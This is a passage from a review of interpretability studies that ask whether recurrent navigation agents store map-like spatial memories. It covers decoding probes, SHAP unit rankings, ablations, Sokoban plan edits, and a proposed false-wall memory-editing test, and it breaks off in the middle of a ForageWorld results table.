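The ObjectGoal agent with the small image network nearly always fails. The better ObjectGoal agent fails in more than half of its episodes, so its memory is that of a mediocre searcher.

Each agent has an untrained counterpart as a control. In the ResNet18 versions, only the GRU is random, because the image network keeps what it learned from photographs. If the trained agent does better, the difference must come from the GRU's training. In the small-network versions, everything is random, so the trained agent may do better just because it processes images better.

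All eight networks followed the same human-steered paths, which included deliberate collisions and returns. The group fitted a separate set of gradient-boosted trees for each fact and tested it on 42 further paths, totaling about 20,000 steps, in rooms outside the training set. The score is the correlation between the trees' predictions and the true values.

### What the labels measure

AI2-THOR covers the floor of a room with a square grid and lists the grid points where the agent can stand. For reachability, the group drew three circles around the agent, with radii of 2, 4 and 6 grid steps, and marked a spot every 30 degrees on each circle. That gives 12 directions and 36 spots. A spot counts as reachable if

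$$\min_{q \in Q} \lVert p - q \rVert \le \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $p$ is the spot, $Q$ is the set of grid points where the agent can stand, and $g$ is the distance between neighbouring grid points. The limit is half the diagonal of a grid square. On open floor no spot can be further than that from the nearest grid point, so a spot fails the test only when furniture or a wall has removed the points around it. The simulator's default spacing is 0.25 m, which would put the circles 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the agent.

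The rule doesn't depend on the route, so a spot on the far side of a narrow table counts as reachable if the agent could stand there, even if it would have to walk round the table first. The 36 labels are closer to a small, coarse occupancy map centred on the agent than to a list of possible moves.

Three yes-or-no labels describe visit history. They record whether the agent has been at its current location before, whether it has been there facing the same way, and whether it has been there facing the same way with the same camera tilt. If the agent crosses the middle of a room going north and later crosses the same spot going south, the first label is yes and the other two are no.

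All three labels concern the agent's current location. A decoder could also use a full visit history to predict whether the agent had been to any other spot in the room. The labels could be decodable from much less, such as a few units that respond differently to a view the network has processed before.

### Reachable floor in front and behind

Among the ObjectGoal networks, the better agent predicted reachability much more accurately than the other three. For the spot two grid steps straight ahead, its correlation was 0.45 and its ROC AUC was 0.75. This is a moderate result, since that correlation accounts for only a fifth of the variance.

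The scores also depended on direction. They were highest in front of the agent and fell on both sides to their lowest directly behind it. The pattern was the same on all three circles.

One would expect this pattern if the network reads reachability from the current image. When an agent turns around on the spot, the floor it was just looking at is behind it. A memory of the room would still contain that floor, but the hidden state apparently keeps little of it. The labels don't explain the low scores, because decoders could read reachability in every direction from the PointGoal networks, which followed the same paths. If the labels were the problem, for instance because the floor behind a walking agent is nearly always free and leaves a decoder little to predict, those networks would have had low scores too.

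Keeping track of the floor behind is difficult for a recurrent network. Suppose it stores an obstacle by its position relative to the agent, with $x$ pointing right and $y$ pointing ahead. An obstacle 2 m ahead is at $(0, 2)$. After the agent turns right by 90 degrees the obstacle is at $(-2, 0)$, and after it walks 1 m forward the obstacle is at $(-2, -1)$. The network has to apply

$$p_{t+1} = R(-\Delta\theta)\,(p_t - \Delta p)$$

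to everything it remembers at every step, where $\Delta p$ is the agent's movement, $\Delta\theta$ is its turn and $R$ is a rotation. A GRU can multiply stored values one by one, but a rotation mixes them in proportions that depend on the turn, and the GRU has to learn an approximation from reward alone. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names this as a general weakness of end-to-end agents, which have to learn the transformation implicitly.

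An agent with full GPS+Compass could avoid the problem by storing obstacles in coordinates fixed to its starting point. The ObjectGoal agents receive only the image and the kind of target, so they would have to work out their movement from successive images. They don't seem to do this. The agent's direction from its starting point was about as hard to decode from the better ObjectGoal agent as from the controls, and its distance was only slightly easier to decode. Without a usable estimate of its position, the agent cannot easily keep a metric map of the room.

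### Why untrained networks can predict reachability

In PointGoal, even the untrained networks predicted reachability in all directions. To find out why, the researchers removed one source of information at a time, replacing either the target's distance and direction with random noise or the image with zeros.

| Input that remains | Best-predicted spots | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Image and target reading | All directions, even in untrained networks | Both of the sources below |
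| Image only | In front of the agent | Visual features of floor and obstacles |
| Target reading only | Behind the agent | Recent changes in the reading |

Recent distance readings explain the result for the spots behind the agent. If an agent walks straight towards its target, the distance reading might go from 3.00 m to 2.75 m to 2.50 m. The agent was half a metre further back two steps ago, so the floor half a metre behind it must be free. Even an untrained GRU holds a faint trace of the reading from two steps ago, which is enough for the trees to predict that the spot is free.

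With the image alone, navigation training made no difference to the ResNet18 version. It did help the small image network, whose untrained counterpart was worse at predicting whether the spot straight ahead was reachable. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that features learned from photographs are already good enough for the reachability that PointGoal requires.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ObjectGoal result, where the trained ResNet18 agent clearly beat its control. The two untrained ResNet18 networks have nearly the same design and received the same images, so they should score about equally when noise replaces the target reading. If they do, the trained PointGoal agent extracts no more about obstacles from the image than the ObjectGoal control does, and only ObjectGoal training improved on what an untrained network extracts. An ObjectGoal agent has good reason to learn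 more about what it sees because it searches by sight, whereas a PointGoal agent in a single room can mostly follow its target reading.

The sensor tests also have a weakness that affects the trained networks but not the untrained ones. The trained networks had always received both inputs and had not been trained on noise or blank images, which may have disturbed the rest of their hidden state.

In both tasks, most of the decoded reachability can be traced to the current image or the last few readings. Little of it needs to be memory of things the agent can no longer see.

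### A record of visits or a sense of time?

Visit history can't be determined from a single image, so it is the better candidate for real memory. Dwivedi and colleagues plot the decoding scores for visit history but don't state the values. All three visit labels were easier to decode from the better ObjectGoal agent than from the other three ObjectGoal networks. The control had the same ResNet18 features and followed the same paths, so the advantage must come from what the GRU learned. Decoding also improved during training.

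However, the GRU may only have become better at tracking elapsed time, since returns grow more common over the roughly 480 steps of a human-steered path.

The PointGoal agents provide a partial, unplanned check on the clock explanation. They have the same kind of GRU and followed the same paths, but the decoders could not predict visit history from them. If training on any navigation task produced a clock, the PointGoal agents should have one too, and it should have raised their visit scores. ObjectGoal training might still produce a clock where PointGoal training does not, because changing behaviour after 200 steps without finding the object could help an agent search.

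The forced paths also make the PointGoal result hard to interpret. The agent succeeds in over 90% of its episodes, each within one room, so it will seldom still be walking after 400 steps. On the human paths it often was, because it had to follow them past its target and around the room. The missing visit history may be due more to these unfamiliar conditions than to the agent.

Training a decoder on the step number alone would settle much of this and take very little compute, since the group trained and evaluated the trees in 8 seconds on a single graphics card.

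If the memory of visits is real, it more plausibly comes from recognising repeated views than from storing a list of coordinates, because the ObjectGoal agent's position could be decoded only poorly. An agent that recognises views should detect a return better when it faces the same way as before, because a doorway looks different from the other side. Comparing the published correlations for the three labels wouldn't be a fair test of this, because returns to a location are more common than returns with the same heading. An experimenter could instead take only returns to old locations and check whether the decoder's confidence drops when the agent faces a new direction.

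The PointGoal agents were better equipped to record positions, though less so than they first appear. Dwivedi's group calls their target input a GPS+Compass sensor, but it gives only the target's distance and direction relative to the agent. An agent 3 m south of the target and facing north gets the same reading as one 3 m west of it and facing east. The group points out that returning to a place produces a repeated reading, which could reveal a visit. With the image blanked out, the untrained networks predicted visits slightly better than the trained ones. PointGoal training seems to make the GRU discard this information, which the group suggests may not matter for the task.

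### Which units carry the information, and does the agent need them?

Having found information in the hidden state, the group looked for the units that carry it. They used SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the hidden units, and the payoff is the decoder's output for one example. The share of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \right].$$

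Here $M$ is the number of units, $R$ runs over all the orders in which the units can be revealed to the decoder, and $P_i^R$ is the set of units revealed before $i$. The function $f$ is the decoder's expected output given only those units.

Suppose a decoder predicts a 20% chance of an obstacle without input from either of two units. With unit A alone it predicts 60%, with unit B alone 50%, and with both 80%. If A is added first, it contributes 40 points and B contributes 20. If B is added first, each contributes 30. On average, A contributes 35 points and B 25, which add up to the full 60-point rise. To rank the units, the group averaged the absolute size of these contributions over all test examples.

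Only a few units scored highly for each fact. In the better ObjectGoal agent, unit 10 tended to be high when the target was visible, and unit 402 tended to be high when something blocked the way ahead. In one example with a bowl as the target, unit 10 was negative at a distance of 3 m and positive at 1 m.

SHAP ranks units by how useful they are to the decoder, but the agent may not use the same units. To test this, the researchers fixed selected units at their average values and let the agents navigate.

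| Units fixed at their average | ObjectGoal, ResNet18 | PointGoal, small image network |
|---|---|---|
| Target units | SPL falls sharply with only 10; success falls as more go | Drastic drop with only 6 |
| Reachability units | SPL falls somewhat; success rises | Almost no change with 50 |
| Units for distance from the start | No test reported | With 50, success and SPL near zero |
| Random units | No significant change | Almost no change with 50 |
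| Visit-history units | No test reported | No test reported |

The ObjectGoal agent clearly relies on the units that signal its target. The reachability result is odder. If SPL falls while success rises, the successful paths must have become longer, and the group suggests that the agent explored more. A blocked move covers no distance, so extra collisions would hardly affect SPL. Counting collisions would test more directly whether these units help the agent avoid obstacles. For PointGoal, removing the reachability units made almost no difference. Other units may carry the same information, or the agent may not need it.

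The units for distance from the start show that a unit's label can be misleading. In PointGoal, decoders could predict how far the agent was from its starting point. Removing the 50 units most relevant to that prediction stopped the agent from reaching its goal, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit. But the top-ranked unit barely changed during navigation, with a variance of 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, or a standard deviation of about 0.00007 for a unit that can range from −1 to 1. Six of the 50 units also ranked among the top 50 for distance to the target, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop in performance. The agent needed to know how far it still had to go, so we can't tell from its failure whether it remembered its starting point.

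A nearly constant unit can rank first because trees split examples at thresholds and ignore scale. A difference of 0.00007 can separate examples as well as a difference of 1. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the unit's tiny variations might carry information, or that the trees might combine a constant with a target unit. Either way, the agent's linear output layer could hardly use such small variations unless it gave them enormous weights.

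In their conclusion, the group writes that the ObjectGoal agent encodes visited locations to avoid returning to them, but they did not test this. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the effect of disabling the visit-history units. The natural outcome to measure would be the number of returns. If the units help a recurrent agent avoid visited locations, disabling them should produce more returns than disabling the same number of random units. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) counted returns for agents built on large AI models and found fewer when the agent kept an explicit grid map.

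The labels also leave out information that affects performance. When the group disabled half of the units that were irrelevant to every fact the decoders could read, the ObjectGoal agent's SPL fell only from 0.227 to 0.204, but the PointGoal agent's fell from 0.714 to 0.314 and its success rate from 0.879 to 0.578. The group infers that these units encode things it had not thought to look for. These could include spatial memory that reachability and visit labels don't capture, or they could be unrelated to space, such as when to stop.

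### Does a depth camera make a map unnecessary?

The iSEE labels extend at most six grid steps from the agent. Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode a larger floor plan from the sighted *DD-PPO* agent, which has a depth camera and GPS+Compass. They trained the same decoder they had used for the blind agent. Training the agent raised one of their two metrics, the decoder's balanced accuracy, but slightly lowered the other, its intersection over union, to 40.1%.

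The sighted agent's 40.1% isn't comparable with the blind agent's 32.5%. The sighted agent had trained only on Gibson buildings, so the group trained and tested its decoder on Gibson, whereas the blind agent's tests used Matterport3D. It is more useful to compare each agent with an untrained network. Training raised the blind agent's score by 20 points and lowered the sighted agent's by almost 3. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that if a sighted agent does keep a map, it is considerably harder to decode.

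The gain of almost 9 points in balanced accuracy suggests that the trained network kept some information about the layout, though possibly not much. The final hidden state contains traces of the last depth image, and a rough memory of the path would also help a decoder mark free floor, as it would for the blind agent.

A memory transplant would have been more informative, but the group considered it infeasible because the depth-camera agent's first trips are already so close to the shortest path that a second agent has almost nothing to gain. Giving the second agent the sighted agent's memory but no camera might work around this. A blind agent has plenty of room to improve, so any useful knowledge of the building in that memory should shorten its paths. The second agent would need a recurrent network of the same shape as the first and would have to learn to read that memory, as the original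 second agents did.

Wijmans and colleagues offer two conjectures to explain the mixed result. One is that the camera makes the task too easy to require a map. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on any simple solution that earns the reward, and an agent that can see openings and knows the direction of its target can often steer towards the opening closest to that direction. On this view, the blind agent built a map because no simpler solution earned the reward.

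*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), a later study of a different agent, fits this conjecture. It compares an LSTM agent with one whose memory is modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. The hippocampus-like agent tended to visit landmarks and then join a habitual path, wherever it had started. The LSTM agent with rich visual input had fewer such converging paths, which the paper attributes to a strategy closer to visual search, because the image already contains much information about the goal. The paper infers this strategy from the shapes of the paths, but an agent could search by sight and still remember where it had looked.

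The other conjecture is that sighted agents keep a sparser record, such as a topological graph, and rely on the camera for the details. An agent would then remember that the kitchen connects to the hall but not where the kitchen's walls are. A decoder that labels every cell of a grid would do badly on such a memory even if the agent used it all the time.

A decoder could help distinguish the conjectures. It would take the agent's hidden state and the positions of two places the agent has passed, and predict whether a passage joins them directly. An agent that only steers by sight should retain little about passages it left behind several rooms ago. The test would have to focus on passages the agent saw but didn't use, since a memory of the route is enough to identify the ones it walked through.

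### What a real robot's memory holds

Simulated agents can pause at every step, but a fast-moving robot has to act while its sensor readings go out of date. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied an agent controlling such a robot over 262 episodes in a real building. The agent's recurrent memory is a GRU, as in iSEE.

A decoder trained to draw an occupancy map from the GRU's hidden state recovered some of the scene's structure. The map covers 3 by 3 m, which is about the width of iSEE's outermost circle and smaller than many single rooms. The result is therefore evidence that the robot remembers which nearby floor is free or blocked, but it can't show that the robot remembers the layout of the building.

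The study reports no comparison with an untrained network. That comparison matters because, in the iSEE results, networks that had never learned to navigate could also predict which nearby spots were free. For a patch this small, it would also help to know how well a decoder does with the robot's current sensor readings alone.

Janny and colleagues also decoded the robot's future positions and found evidence of fairly precise plans over a limited horizon. Wijmans's group had similarly been able to predict their blind agent's position about ten steps ahead. A robot at speed can't stop or turn at once, so its current velocity largely determines where it will be a moment later, even without a plan. Predicting its position further ahead requires information about its planned actions. But the robot can form a short plan from its current view and the target's direction, so it could have such a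 plan in memory without having a map.

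## Do agents act on the spatial information found in their memory?

Decoding a floor plan from an agent's memory does not by itself show that the agent acts on it. A stricter test is to edit the memory and check whether the agent's route changes as predicted. If the experimenter writes a wall into the memory where the building has an open door, an agent that relies on a map should go round by another door and behave as usual on trips that don't involve the first door.

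The change in behaviour after an edit also has to exceed what random damage of the same size would cause, because almost any large disturbance of the hidden state could make an agent wander and take a longer path. Neither the iSEE ablations nor the memory transplant tested a prediction as specific as a detour through another door.

### A maze agent that keeps its memory between attempts

Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, put memories back into the agent that formed them. The agent is a GRU with 128 hidden units that moves one square at a time through random 10 by 10 mazes with about 30% of the squares blocked. It sees only the 3 by 3 area around it and receives neither its own position nor the goal's, so it has to search on its first attempt. When it reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start of the same maze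 without changing its hidden state.

Li and Liu trained the agent with an evolutionary method. In each round, they created 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network, tested them on 200 new mazes, and shifted the weights towards the copies with the shortest final routes. After training, the agent reached 96% of its goals in 10,000 unfamiliar mazes, with a path optimality of 0.92 on its last attempt. If that figure is the shortest possible length divided by the length walked, the final routes were about 9% longer than necessary.

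The agent's routes get shorter from one attempt to the next, so it must remember something about the maze. Remembering a sequence of turns would be enough to shorten them, because the start and the goal don't move.

### Comparing memories with pictures of routes

To find out what the agent remembers, Li and Liu compared its hidden states with pictures of its routes. They turned each route into a grey image of 21 by 21 pixels, which they call a ridge representation. The brightness of a pixel $u$ is

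$$I(u) = \max_i \, \max\{0,\ \alpha - \beta\, d(u, p_i)\},$$

where $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the points on the route, $d$ is distance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how bright the route is and how fast it fades. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, a pixel on the route has brightness 1, a pixel two units away has 0.5, and anything four or more units away is black. Every route becomes a list of 441 numbers, whatever its length, and similar routes produce similar lists.

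Canonical correlation analysis then looks for patterns that the two sets of numbers share. If $h$ is the hidden state and $r$ is the image, the method finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that give

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b} \ \mathrm{corr}(a^\top h,\ b^\top r).$$

For instance, $b$ might subtract the brightness of the left half of the image from that of the right half, which gives a high number for routes that head east. If some weighted sum of hidden units is also high for those routes and low for the others, $\rho_1$ is close to 1. The method then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Li and Liu report that each of the first ten correlations exceeded 0.8.

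Even unrelated data can produce sizeable correlations, because the method searches so many combinations. With 4,000 samples, 128 units and 441 pixels, pure noise would give a first correlation of about 0.5 on the samples used for the fit. Li and Liu report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks in their text, which is surprisingly low. But their plot for a random network shows strong correlations in the first few pairs and a sharp drop from the fourth.

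*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, explains this control more fully. For every step of 10,000 routes, the researchers drew a random hidden state and adjusted it until the network's output layer chose the same move as the trained agent. The correlations again collapsed after the third pair, while the trained agents' correlations stayed above 0.7 for all ten pairs.

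The number three probably comes from averaging the hidden states along each route into a single point. An average of otherwise random states can carry little more than the share of moves in each direction, and because the four shares add up to one, only three are independent. The trained agent's memory must also reflect something else about the route, such as the order of its turns. But the control states were drawn independently at each step, so they could not contain information about earlier views. An untrained GRU that received the same views as the trained agent would be a stronger control.

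### A map of obstacles or a code for the route?

Li and Liu conclude that the agent has internalised direction, distance and the layout of obstacles, but the ridge image contains only the route. A dark patch could be a wall or open floor that the agent had no reason to cross. If two mazes have the same best route but different walls elsewhere, their images are identical, so a high correlation with these images cannot show that the memory contains those walls.

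The way Li and Liu collected hidden states makes a map of the maze even harder to find. They repeatedly fed the network the views along one efficient route, starting from random hidden states, and kept the runs in which the network chose the moves of that route. These hidden states can contain the route and the walls beside it, but not a dead end that the agent found on its first search. The agent might have a map of the rest of the maze when it explores normally, and this analysis would miss it.

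The follow-up makes a narrower claim that fits the data better. For one maze agent, Li and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of route images with the distances between the matching points in the hidden state, and found a correlation of 0.95. The agent's memory is therefore similar for similar routes. They call this a "geometric map of the agent's behavioral repertoire", which is a map of possible routes rather than of the maze.

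Li and Liu also tested whether the agent uses these dimensions of its hidden state. Their introduction reports that perturbing the most informative ones doubled path length and halved success, but the paper has no table or plot of either result. It reports convergence time instead, which is how long the agent takes to settle on a route. The experimenters started the agent with different hidden states:

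| Hidden state at the start | Most common convergence time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary start | About 250 steps |
| State from an efficient route | About 50 steps |
| Same state, with only the route-related dimensions kept and the rest randomised | About 50 steps |
| Same state, with the route-related dimensions randomised and the rest kept | About 250 steps |

This is good evidence that the agent uses the information in the decoded dimensions. The agent received no extra training to read an implanted memory, yet the memory still eliminated most of its search. Randomising the route-related dimensions returned the agent to its usual search time, whereas general damage would probably have made it slower than an agent starting from scratch.

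However, the experiments lack random perturbations of equal size. Li and Liu mention that signals from weakly correlated dimensions brought negligible gains, but they give no numbers. The follow-up describes the procedure in detail, and it too compares the top dimensions with all of the rest. Randomising the larger group did no harm, but this may be a weak test, because the number of dimensions is a poor measure of the size of a change. If the hidden state varies a great deal along the route-related dimensions and hardly at all along the others, randomising the others would barely move it. The experimenters could check this by measuring how far each edit moves the 128 units, then applying random shifts of the same length.

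Even with that control, the experiment would show only that the agent uses a memory of its route. The implanted state apparently came from the same replay of one route's views, so it could not have included a wider map, yet it still cut the search to about 50 steps. An experimenter could test for a map by blocking the remembered route after the implant. An agent that also knew the other passages would take the shortest detour, while one that knew only the route would have to search again.

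### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

Experiments on agents that play Sokoban come closer to the required standard, because the researchers predict which way the agent will go after an edit. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The agent's recurrent network has three layers, each with a grid of memory that matches the board. Each layer stores a separate vector of 32 numbers for every square, so an experimenter knows which numbers to edit to change what the agent stores about one square.

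The group trained linear decoders to predict what the agent would later do at each square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, or "never" if it wouldn't. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. These decoders did far better than decoders that received only the picture of the board.

For each possible answer $k$, a decoder has a weight vector $w_k$, and it chooses the answer with the highest score $w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is the square's memory. To write answer $k$ into a square, the group replaced $g$ with $g + w_k$. The score for $k$ becomes

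$$w_k^\top (g + w_k) = w_k^\top g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2,$$

so it always rises. Whether the agent's behaviour also changes is an empirical question.

The group built 25 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. Without edits, the agent takes the short path. The group added the vector for "never" to squares on the short path at every step. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto it. In another 200 levels, they used the same method to make the agent push a box the long way round. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length.

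| Layer edited | Agent's path: decoder / random vectors | Box's path: decoder / random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The random vectors show why an equal-sized control matters. On average they sent the agent along the long path in about 30% of levels, but their success varied widely between sets. In the third layer, the average was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets, so at least one set must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. An experimenter who had tried only that set might have concluded that it encoded the path. The decoder's vectors worked consistently, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points.

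In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each of the 96 channels in a similar network without relying on decoders. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board, and they found that 59 of the channels represent future moves. For instance, a high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

The network builds its plan by extending these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At an obstacle, the channels take negative values, which spread back along the planned path and erase its last few steps. An alternative path can then replace the blocked one. Researchers can trace through the network's weights how information about a wall changes the route.

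To test how much the 59 path channels matter, the group removed what each had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the previous observation alone. This removed the stored plan but kept anything the network could work out again from the board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Removing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't represent paths. These last two tests involved the same number of channels, but the changes to them were not necessarily the same size. The method would also suit sighted navigation agents, because it separates stored information from what the agent can see again.

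In a second test, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different next step by editing its activations. The scores below are the percentage of 10,000 steps on which they succeeded.

| What the experimenters edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Decoder's direction for box movements | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
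| Decoder's direction for agent movements | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning, because changing the channel that holds the next action is almost the same as choosing the action for the agent. The agent-movement scores are low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was. But changing the memory along the decoder's direction worked less than half as often as changing the channels themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because decoders also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

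Both Sokoban agents see the whole board at every step, so they don't have to remember where the walls are. The experimenters changed the agents' plans by writing "never" into a square, which changes an agent's intention to enter the square but not its information about the floor there. Bush and colleagues also show levels in which a wall appears partway through and the agent revises its plan, though the agent can see the new wall. The results are strong evidence that a recurrent network can store a plan and follow it, but they don't show that it navigates by its memory of places it can no longer see.

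### The false-wall test

No published study appears to have taken a recurrent agent that sees only part of its surroundings, written a false memory of a wall or a visit into its hidden state, and predicted the detour it would take. Such an experiment would apply the precise edits of the Sokoban studies to an agent that has to remember its surroundings.

Such a test could use a building where two doors lead from a hall to a far room, with a 10 m route through the north door and a 14 m route through the south door. Like Li and Liu's agent, the agent would keep its memory between attempts, but it would also receive its position and its target's coordinates so that the experimenter could give it new trips. It would first see both doors open and then move to a spot where it can see neither.

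To find the right edit, the experimenter could make two versions of each building, one with an open door and one with a wall in its place. A program would steer the agent along the same path in both, past the door but never through it, until the door was well out of sight. The agent's movements would be identical, so the difference between its two hidden states should come from what it saw at the door. Averaging this difference over many buildings with a door in the same position would give a vector for "wall here".

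The experimenter would add this vector once, leave the building unchanged, and let the agent navigate. One edit should be enough because the agent cannot correct it by looking at the door.

| Trip after the edit | Agent that uses a map | Agent that stores only its route through the north door |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to far room, false wall in the north door | South door from the outset, 14 m | North door, 10 m |
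| Far room to hall, same edit | South door, 14 m | North door, 10 m |
| From one side of the hall to the other, same edit | No change | No change |
| Hall to far room, false wall in the south door | North door, 10 m | North door, 10 m |

The return trip helps show whether the edit wrote a false wall into the agent's memory or a plan, such as "turn right". A changed plan would produce the same turn wherever the agent started. A false wall should make the agent turn right on some trips and left on others, and should not affect trips that don't need the door. Random shifts of the same length would show how often the agent takes the south door just because its memory was disturbed.

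*Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) uses a similar set of comparisons for a controller with an explicit internal map. It separates changes to the environment that should alter the chosen route from changes that should not. Another condition preserves how often each kind of change occurs overall but removes the relation between changes in different places. The same approach would also apply to edits of a hidden state.

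Writing a false visit into an agent's memory would test in the same way whether it uses a visit history. Suppose an agent is looking for a refrigerator and has two unexplored rooms ahead of it, one of them the kitchen. If the false visit is to the kitchen, an agent that uses its visit history should search the other room first and take longer to succeed. If the false visit is to the other room, it should go to the kitchen sooner. If the edit only damaged the memory in general, the search would take longer in both cases.

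Researchers have begun to study false memories in agents that store their memories as text, which is easy to edit. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent's notes contained the false belief that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. After the experimenters erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. *When Memory Lies* (2026) gave agents built on vision-language models a written record of which squares of an icy grid were safe, then changed the grid and let them navigate with the outdated record. This second study closely resembles the false-wall test, but its map is a list of sentences that the experimenters supplied.

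An LSTM or GRU has no such list and no memory grid like the Sokoban agent's. If it stores a wall, it may spread the information over many units that also hold other things, and the direction to edit along may depend on where the agent is. The closest precedent for editing a single wall comes from transformers, which have no recurrent state. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) notes that earlier work had struggled to edit maze information along directions found by linear decoders. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features, and found features for individual connections between maze squares. In one of its two models, each connection had its own single feature. If a recurrent navigator had similar features for the doors of a building, an experimenter could close one door in its memory and leave the others open.

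## Which training conditions produce a map-like memory?

The same kind of network can learn very different things depending on the buildings, coordinates or senses it trains with. For example, whether an agent remembers doors may depend on how it learned to navigate, and an experimenter can edit the agent's memory so that a door is closed only if the agent remembers doors.

### One building, learned by heart

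Wijmans and colleagues trained versions of their blind agent, each in one of three buildings. They kept the network and training procedure the same but changed the coordinates. The ordinary blind agent's coordinates are measured from where it starts each episode, so the same doorway has different coordinates on each trip. In this experiment, they gave every position and target in one fixed coordinate system for the whole building.

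These agents averaged an SPL of 99 during training and did not follow walls. They always reached their targets in the building they trained in but never did so in a new building.

Single-building agents must store what they learned in their weights. With fixed coordinates, an agent's position, heading and target determine its best action. If the only door out of a bedroom is at (3, 5), an agent at (1, 2) with a target in the hall should always go to (3, 5), and training can build that rule into the weights. Nothing that happens during the episode would improve the choice, so the agent doesn't need to store the layout in its hidden state. Clearing the hidden state at every step would test this. Doing so stopped the ordinary blind agent from reaching its targets, but it should hardly affect a single-building agent.

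The weights may well contain a map, since the same weights guide the agent between many starts and goals. But the agent cannot change that map during a test. In a new building, the same coordinates belong to different rooms, and the agent has never had to learn to handle walls that aren't where it expects them.

The number of buildings is only part of the reason ordinary training prevents this kind of memorising. Over 2 billion steps, the blind agent returned to each of its 483 training buildings many times, but it had no camera to recognise them by, and its coordinates reset every episode. Wijmans and colleagues point out that even the training buildings were therefore effectively unknown to it each time.

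The experiment changed the number of buildings and the coordinates together. Training an agent in one building with coordinates that start afresh would help separate their effects. The agent's weights could hold the floor plan, but it would have to work out from its collisions where on that plan it had started. O'Keefe and Nadel's definition of a cognitive map requires this ability. An LSTM may be capable of it, since Wijmans and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which LSTMs trained to navigate a single environment learned to locate themselves in it.

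### Foraging in a new arena each time

The ordinary blind agent makes one trip and then loses its memory, so it gains little from remembering anything off its route. A map is more useful to an agent that stays in one environment and has to return to several sites. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a simulated world where agents have to do this.

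The arena is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena. Food comes from cows, which live in scattered patches. Eating depletes a patch, which refills slowly, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Lakes stay in place, and predators chase the agent when they see it. An episode can last 100,000 steps but usually ends earlier because the agent dies. Each episode takes place in a newly generated arena.

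At each step the agent receives the reward

$$R = 0.1 \left( 1 + \sum_{v} \mathrm{sign}(v - 5) \right),$$

where $v$ runs over its health, food, water and energy, and 5 is half of the maximum. An agent with all four above half earns 0.5 per step. (The paper describes the reward as positive only in that case, but by this formula an agent with two of the four below half still earns 0.1.) The agent earns nothing directly for exploring, or for remembering a patch and returning to it.

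The agent is a GRU with 512 hidden units, trained for 3 billion steps. It receives no position reading, though the grid has the same orientation in every arena, so it could track its position by adding up its moves. The standard version of the agent also had help with this. Besides the reward, its training included an auxiliary loss, an extra quantity for the learning algorithm to reduce:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right].$$

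Here $p_t$ is the agent's true position relative to its starting point, and $\hat{p}_t$ is the position the network predicts from its hidden state.

In a new arena, the trained agent first walked out from the centre in loops that grew longer and pointed in new directions, until it had covered most of the ground. It then travelled mainly by direct routes between patches it had already found, but still explored some. An agent without a recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

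The agent sees at most five squares in any direction, so it can't steer by sight towards a patch 30 squares away. A direct return therefore suggests that it remembers at least the patch's direction. It could do this by storing the coordinates of a few patches and tracking its own position, without remembering the obstacles in between.

### Which patch does the agent go back to?

To find out what guides these returns, Simmons-Edler and colleagues took each occasion on which an agent ate at a patch, went back 50 steps, and compared the patch it was about to visit with others it knew. They fitted a logistic regression,

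$$\log \frac{P(\text{chosen})}{1 - P(\text{chosen})} = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j,$$

where each $x_j$ is a property of the patch and a positive $b_j$ means that agents chose patches with more of that property. The data came from five agents and included 7,978 cases.

| Property of the patch | Coefficient | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|
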